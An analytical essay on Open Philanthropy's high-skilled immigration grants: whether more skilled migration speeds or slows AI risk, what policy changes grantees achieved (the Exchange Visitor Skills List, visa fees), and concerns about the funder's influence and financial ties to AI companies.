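Sign uncertainty can make a goal much less attractive even when success seems likely to help. Suppose reaching a goal has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is only 20 units, before accounting for the cost of the work or the chance that it fails. Muehlhauser said that sign uncertainty was often enough for Open Philanthropy not to prioritize a goal.

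Open Philanthropy later commissioned a survey on such goals. For *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people with relevant knowledge in late 2022 and asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. The think tank received 107 responses but shares the results only on request.

### The dispute among effective altruists

Effective altruists have argued about the same question online. A supporter of the Talent Mobility Fund suggested that bringing more skilled people to rich countries could help make AI safe by securing the American lead over China. Someone replied that it could also speed up AI, leaving less time for safety work. The supporter answered that companies such as OpenAI need talent for safety research too, and that the overall effect depends on how seriously those companies take the risks.

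Others discussed whether to slow AI down by restricting high-skilled immigration. Most who replied were skeptical. Several thought immigration law was too hard to change, and that anyone worried about AI could use political effort better elsewhere. One said that visa problems had forced many valuable safety researchers to leave Berkeley, a center of the field. Another doubted that officials could separate AI work from other work, since even an economist's simple regression can count as machine learning.

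One participant in the discussion said that Open Philanthropy would be making a mistake if its grants made it much easier for AI labs to hire abroad, but thought that the link between general immigration and AI progress might be too diffuse to matter. The same person said there may be no advocacy group that wants more skilled immigration for AI safety research and all fields outside AI, but not for other AI work. A funder that wanted such a policy might have to create the group itself.

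An illustrative calculation shows that a small effect can still matter if the stakes are high enough. Suppose that 2 of every 100 additional migrants work on advanced AI, and that each of the other 98 brings $1 million in spillovers, measured in the funder's unit. Each AI researcher would have to do $49 million of harm to cancel those gains. The funder values a year of healthy life at 100,000 units, so the deaths of 8 billion people with 40 healthy years left each would be a loss of 32 quadrillion units. An AI researcher who raised the chance of human extinction by one in 650 million would therefore cancel the benefits from 49 other migrants, while one who lowered it by the same amount would double them.

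Nobody can measure a change that small. If harm and benefit seem equally likely and equally large, they cancel out in expectation, and the decision depends on the ordinary economic case. Someone who expects even slightly more harm than benefit, or the reverse, could reach a very different answer.

### A researcher who moves from China to the United States

When an AI researcher leaves a Chinese lab for an American one, the move might bring American companies' date for transformative AI forward by *x* days and delay the Chinese date by *y* days. If American companies are ahead, their lead grows by *x* + *y* days, but the world has *x* fewer days to prepare. One person would shift these dates by far less than a day, but how the added lead compares with the lost preparation time depends only on the ratio of *y* to *x*.

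Let *L* be the value of an extra day of American lead, *P* the value of an extra day of preparation, and *S* the value of any additional safety work that the researcher does after moving. Then:

net effect = *L*(*x* + *y*) − *Px* + *S*

If a longer lead is valuable and the researcher does no safety work, the move does good when *P*/*L* is less than 1 + *y*/*x*. The table shows this calculation for several moves, using invented numbers.

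| Move | American date | Chinese date | When the move does good |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a Chinese lab to an American lab | 2 days sooner | 1 day later | A day of preparation is worth less than 1.5 days of lead |
| From Germany to an American lab | 2 days sooner | No change | A day of preparation is worth less than 1 day of lead |
| From a Chinese lab to a country with little AI industry | No change | 1 day later | A longer American lead has any value |
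| From a Chinese lab to safety research in the United States | No change | 1 day later | The lead and the safety work together have positive value |

People who trust American companies to use a lead for testing and safeguards will assign *L* a high value and will usually welcome the move to an American lab. Those who think no company yet knows how to control transformative AI will assign *P* a high value and may oppose the move. *L* could even be negative if a growing American lead led China to take more risks to catch up, the kind of arms race Open Philanthropy worried about.

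The Chinese researcher is a favorable case for IFP's argument because the move takes talent away from China, the main rival, but most foreign AI researchers come from elsewhere. According to Kraus, about a third of elite researchers come from India and China combined. Project Paperclip 2.0 would raise *y* by recruiting directly from Chinese labs, but an official campaign might also provoke a stronger response from China.

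Espionage could reduce the benefit. Kraus acknowledged that a few Chinese researchers might pass secrets to their government but argued that companies can vet staff and tighten security, and that China is already too close behind to gain much by copying.

One effective altruist considered Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore as places that might take Chinese researchers (the third row of the table). The plan would slow Chinese AI without speeding up American AI. If it also attracted people who would otherwise have gone to the United States, the world would gain time, but the American lead might shrink.

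### Clancy's model of growth and danger

Clancy's study of engineered viruses is the most detailed attempt by anyone at Open Philanthropy to weigh faster progress against its dangers, though the views are his own. Speeding up science by a year would bring gains in income and health a year sooner, but also the "time of perils", when such viruses become a serious threat.

Whether faster science does harm depends on how much the long-run future is worth and whose forecasts of extinction are right. If the specialists are right, faster science does harm when the future beyond the period the model can predict is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of present global welfare. If the generalist forecasters are right, the threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years.

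Clancy estimated a chance of about 6% that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He multiplied a 25% chance that the specialists are right by a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have not yet been made, and by a 50% chance that faster science can't also speed up the defenses. He noted that the losses in the bad cases could still be larger than the gains in all the others. But he distrusted his model when applied so far from historical experience, and recommended that funders treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with exceptions for unusually dangerous fields such as research that makes viruses more harmful.

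Clancy left the dangers of AI itself out of his model, because large companies drive AI progress from outside the academic system that science policy affects. In *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI would keep advancing "whether or not we do anything with science policy". This is a good reason to ignore AI when judging peer review reform, but a weaker one when judging visas, since AI companies hire many immigrants and IFP wants to help researchers move from universities to companies. AI immigration may therefore belong among his exceptions.

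Clancy's later work treats the two goals separately. *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, which he published in April 2026, estimates that raising the rate of American technological progress by 5% for one year would be worth about $1.2 trillion. The estimate counts gains in income and health but doesn't subtract anything for risk.

### Does human talent still matter when AI does AI research?

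The arguments on both sides assume that the number and quality of human researchers strongly affect the pace of AI, which may become less true as AI does more of the work. In March 2026, Berger wrote that AIs were starting to do "significant chunks of engineering work themselves". His examples were a compiler (a program that translates code into computer instructions) and Claude Cowork, which the AI company Anthropic built with help from its own coding agent. In each of the previous few years, he had expected progress to slow, but he now considered continued fast progress the default.

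If AI systems can replace most engineers, an additional engineer makes less difference to either country's pace. But a researcher who directs many AI agents may achieve more. AI companies were still paying heavily for people in early 2026, when Berger wrote that some candidates for the funder's own jobs could earn millions of dollars a year in safety roles at those companies. Both effects could occur together, making routine engineering less valuable and a small number of exceptional researchers more valuable. For AI, that would favor helping people with the O-1 visa over expanding the H-1B program.

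Safety research may be the clearest case for bringing in more people. According to Berger, a lack of funding and talent had become the main obstacle to technical safety work by early 2025, and the funder increased its grants for that work from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Visas for safety researchers would serve both its AI program and its immigration work. They would also avoid much of the uncertainty about whether the net effect is good or bad, although some safety research makes AI more useful and so may speed up its development.

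A student who starts an American PhD in 2027 will probably not finish before 2031, so easier student visas would have little effect on an AI race that ends before then. Helping researchers who already qualify for an O-1 visa could have an effect much sooner.

Rapid AI progress also weakens the economic case for immigration. In his interview, Clancy said his model assumes a 20-year delay before science turns into technology, and a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer predict a policy's effects. He based the 2% partly on forecasts of transformative AI. At that rate, past trends have a 67% chance of still holding after 20 years, compared with 12% if the annual chance of such a change were 10%. In the 10% case, benefits that depend on ideas spreading over decades would count for much less, while the higher pay that migrants receive soon after they move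 would lose little value.

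## Have the grants changed policy, and is the funder's influence a problem?

The earlier calculations all assume that the grants change who can move to the United States. The government did make one important change that the grantees had wanted to the rules for visiting researchers, but the public record doesn't show how much they contributed to it. Since September 2025, the government has mostly gone against what the grantees wanted. Some critics also think Open Philanthropy has too much influence in Washington.

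### What the grantees do

IFP mostly works on rules that federal agencies can change without Congress. Its staff publish research, give agencies technical help and brief congressional offices, according to the Institute for Progress' *Team* page. It chooses issues by importance, tractability and neglectedness, nearly the same criteria its funder uses. A running list by the Institute for Progress (2024) contains 19 letters, comments and other contacts with government between February 2022 and May 2026. IFP also writes guides to existing visas, including one on how American companies can host J-1 researchers for up to five years.

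The Economic Innovation Group has a more ambitious goal. In early 2025 it introduced *Exceptional by Design*, a proposal to "overhaul and expand" high-skilled immigration, according to its *A Policy Stack to Save America*. Raising the H-1B cap, which has been 85,000 since 2005, would take an act of Congress.

Amy Nice, who runs the Fund for Global Talent Mobility and its grants to promote the O-1 and J-1 visas, previously led the Biden administration's immigration policy for scientists and engineers. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Amy Nice* credits her with four agency actions that affected the O-1, the J-1 and two routes to a green card. She did that work before she ran the fund, so the fund's grants didn't cause it. Open Philanthropy's *Fund for Global Talent Mobility High-Skilled Immigration Grants* (2024) doesn't give the number of people the fund has helped to move, so the public can't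 check whether the grant is on course for the 1,100 additional migrants it would need to reach today's bar.

### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government and told agencies to make immigration easier for people in AI and other critical technologies. AILA's *White House Issues Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2023), a notice for immigration lawyers, mentions faster processing of visa applications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness* covers the other main provisions, including visa renewal inside the United States, new H-1B rules, clearer guidance on the O-1A and a program to attract AI talent from abroad. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order relied on powers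 that agencies already had, and larger changes would have required legislation from Congress.

In June 2023, IFP joined a letter urging the acting labor secretary, Julie Su, to update Schedule A, the government's list of shortage occupations. Four months later, the order required the Labor Department to ask the public how to update the list, and IFP responded in May 2024. But in 2025 IFP was still recommending that the government add AI jobs to Schedule A, so the consultation had not led to a new list by then. The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the consultation.

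### The Skills List

A second provision led to a policy change. Some J-1 visitors must return to their home country for two years before they can get a green card or certain work visas. Since 1972, the State Department has used its Exchange Visitor Skills List to decide which countries need their people's skills enough to justify this rule.

*Expelling Excellence* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2024) gives the first public estimate of how many people the list affected. It uses government records of J-1 visitors by country, field and program type, and puts the number at 35,000 to 44,000 high-skilled visitors in an average year. The list often applied to fairly rich countries more than to the poorest.

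They also argued that the list relied on an outdated view of how emigration affects poor countries. In Fiji, a surge in skilled emigration led enough other people to gain skills that they replaced those who left. In the Philippines, changes in American demand for nurses led nine people to become licensed nurses for every one who moved to the United States. Clemens and the Harvard economist William Kerr had proposed a new formula for the list that would have cut the number of high-skilled visitors affected in 2023 from between 30,000 and 40,000 to about 8,200.

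The State Department replaced the list in December 2024, the first update since 2009. Its criteria resemble the Clemens-Kerr formula, but there are large differences:

| | Clemens-Kerr proposal | State Department's 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A country's income group | Countries with income per person below $7,500, adjusted for local prices, stay on the list |
| Adjustments | More fields for small countries and those with high skilled emigration; fewer for those with strong universities or few skilled emigrants | Countries between $7,500 and $15,000 stay on the list if they are small or have lost many people to emigration |
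| Fields | Three new sets, the shortest for richer countries | The same as in 2009 |
| China, India and Brazil | Start with a short list, mainly health fields | Not on the list |

The department removed 37 countries and kept 45. It also applied the change to people from the removed countries who had come under the older lists. Chinese and Indian engineers benefited as much as they would have under the proposal. But Fiji and the Philippines, two of the countries *Expelling Excellence* used as evidence that emigration can increase skills at home, are still on the list.

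*Understanding the New Exchange Visitor Skills List Update*, by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, described the new list as a response to the executive order. There is less evidence that the grantees brought about the new list. The Department of State's *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024) credits only the department's own offices. *Expelling Excellence* came out in September 2024, eleven months after the order and six months after the department sent its rule for White House review. The paper therefore can't be why the order mentioned the list, although its authors may have made the case earlier in private.

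Coefficient Giving has praised IFP's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without IFP. Coefficient Giving is one of IFP's funders and made the statement while announcing that it had hired IFP's co-founder, so this is not independent confirmation.

How much the grants achieved depends on what would have happened without them. If the new list frees 25,000 skilled visitors a year from the two-year rule, and 4% of them stay who would otherwise have left, that would be 1,000 additional migrants a year. The grantees could take credit for all 1,000 if they brought the change forward by a year, but for none if the department would have acted at the same time anyway. At $1 million in spillovers per migrant, credit for all 1,000 would justify about $1 million of grants at today's bar.

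President Trump repealed the order in the first days of his second term, according to Built In's *A Year Into Trump’s Return, His AI Vision Is Coming Into Focus*. The repeal didn't cancel the Skills List, because the State Department had issued it under a separate immigration law. But the department plans to review the list every three years and could put countries back on it.

### The visa fees of 2025 and 2026

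The second Trump administration has tried to restrict several visas that the grantees want more people to use. This table combines information from Freedom Frequency and from O'Brien (2026), in *Closing America’s Front Door*, an article by a member of IFP's immigration team:

| Measure | Effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B payment, September 2025 | Employers pay $100,000 with each new petition for a worker coming from abroad | District courts disagreed; an appeals court has blocked it during the government's appeal |
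| Fixed stays for students, July 2026 | Students get up to four years at a time, so many PhD students need extensions | A court struck it down on November 16, 2026 |
| End of the H-1B grace period, September 2026 | Laid-off workers lose the period of up to 60 days for finding a new employer | Proposed |
| OPT fees, October 2026 | Universities pay up to $100,000 for each graduate | Proposed; comments closed on November 9, 2026 |

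When the H-1B payment appeared, IFP was also opposing a plan to change the H-1B lottery to favor higher wage levels. Jeremy Neufeld, its director of immigration policy, published an analysis arguing that the plan would give more visas to large outsourcing firms, according to the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2025). IFP shares this concern with critics of the H-1B but disagrees with the administration about the remedy. Its staff also wrote for or appeared in several national media outlets, and in August 2026 IFP published a survey of demand for H-1B workers under $100,000 charges.

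The OPT fees would affect more people, because O'Brien reports that more college-educated professionals enter the American workforce each year through OPT than through any work visa. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed charging universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a student for OPT and $30,000 for each later recommendation. A science or engineering graduate who uses all three years would typically cost their university $100,000.

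DHS says the fees would reduce fraud and protect American workers. It says over 10,000 people on OPT had jobs with "highly suspect employers", some of which listed a home address as the workplace of hundreds of students. It also wants to stop employers from using OPT to avoid the H-1B payment, and expects universities to recommend only their most promising students.

The Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) replies that the suspect cases involve about 3% of participants and that DHS could bar the employers instead. DHS had also played down the program's importance by noting that only 20% of international students used it in 2024, but that figure includes students who are years from graduating. IFP puts the share at 54% among graduates and 67% among those with PhDs.

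IFP estimates that after ten years the fees would reduce GDP by $362 billion a year, or about $2,680 per household. It also estimates that about 46,000 fewer Americans would enroll in bachelor's and master's programs each year, because tuition from foreign students helps pay for places for Americans. IFP is probably right that a fee this large would greatly reduce OPT, but its exact figures are much less certain. The economic research it uses implies a fall in participation of anywhere from 23% to 99%. Its own survey asked students whether they would still try to stay, and people don't always do what they say they will.

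IFP had also filed a comment in 2025 criticizing the government's cost analysis for the fixed student stays. A court may reject a rule if the agency failed to answer serious objections raised in such comments, but it is unclear whether this one influenced the ruling.

Grants that pay for defense are hard to judge because nobody can observe which restrictions the government would have adopted without opposition. Working through agencies avoids the need for a vote in Congress, but these events show that the next administration can also reverse the gains without one. However, the H-1B payment could make the fund's work more valuable, since it gives employers more reason to consider the O-1 and J-1.

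### The press investigations

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation into people who worked on AI policy in government while Open Philanthropy funded their salaries. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Fellows worked in several federal departments and for senators who were writing AI legislation. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

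Some critics thought the fellows would draw attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts backed by the funder would help introduce licensing for AI developers, which could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

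Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He added that it funded many groups that don't share its concerns about catastrophic risks, and that licensing would burden large AI companies more than small ones. Horizon said it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct fellows to particular offices. However, in a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though applicants didn't need to hold any particular view.

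A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, focused on limits on exports of advanced computer chips to China. According to Horizon's own profiles, two fellows had worked on these limits. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American customers priority for such chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. The Examiner reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than all the dedicated high-skilled immigration grants since 2021 combined. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

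Both articles are about AI policy, and neither discusses immigration. Politico reported that fellows had worked at DHS and the State Department, which run much of the visa system, but it described them as AI fellows and did not connect them with visas.

Stretton's objection is weaker for the immigration grants, which mainly support outside organizations that argue under their own names. Open Philanthropy also said publicly that its grant to the Economic Innovation Group was for "research and advocacy" to increase high-skilled immigration. Even so, an American engineer who worries that H-1B visas lower pay could object that one wealthy couple's money supports research, lobbying of agencies and a budget model that may all affect the same decision.

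This concern is more serious when the public has no formal chance to respond. The State Department issued the Skills List without inviting comments, under a foreign affairs exemption it has used for exchange visas since 1949. If the grantees did shape the list in private, the grants would look more effective, but the case that donors have too much influence would also be stronger.

### Staff ties

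Matt Clancy and Caleb Watney, who now oversees Clancy's fund, both joined the funder from IFP. Clancy remained a senior fellow at IFP while leading the program that gave it $9.3 million in 2023, though it isn't clear from his public biographies whether the fellowship is paid. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress General Support* (2023) doesn't name the person who investigated those grants.

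The funder has disclosed these ties. Open Philanthropy mentioned Clancy's fellowship when it promoted him to lead the Abundance and Growth Fund, and IFP lists him on its website. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to declare former employers, close friends and other connections. Its lawyers then recommend a remedy, such as telling the people who approve the grant, finding an independent reviewer or removing the staff member from the investigation. Outsiders can't tell from the public policy which remedy applied to IFP's grants.

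Prior experience at IFP could help Clancy and Watney judge its work, but it could also bias them in IFP's favor. An independent estimate of IFP's achievements would therefore be especially useful, and it could draw on people outside a fairly small circle. IFP's fellows include Chad Jones and Ben Jones, whose estimates the funder cites in its case for growth, and its board includes Dan Correa of the Federation of American Scientists, another grantee. These connections don't mean that their work is wrong, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with no connection to one another.

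IFP accepts no money from companies or foreign governments, and names the Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its other supporters. The title page of *Expelling Excellence* discloses Open Philanthropy's support for Clemens. It also identifies Neufeld and Nice as members of IFP, but doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy funds IFP or the fund Nice directs.

### Financial interests in AI companies

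Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and took part in a $124 million funding round in 2021. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board but had no financial interest in the company, according to Levine. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI a $30 million grant for safety work and received no shares in return.

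AI companies employ many immigrants, so easier visas could raise the value of a stake in one. That is a possible conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that anyone made the immigration grants for that reason. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Levine denied that financial gain motivated the funder, its donors or its grantees. Under that pledge, Moskovitz would not profit personally, though a more valuable Anthropic could still leave more money for the causes he supports.

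Other AI wealth may also reach the funder. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Berger expects such fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient Giving has been looking for more large donors, and some of them may have made their money at the companies its AI policy work concerns.

According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving adopted a rule in October 2026 to give a malaria charity any shares it receives from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in those companies. The stated reason is to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent". The rule doesn't cover investments that its donors make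 for themselves, and Coefficient Giving's conflict of interest policy applies only to its staff.
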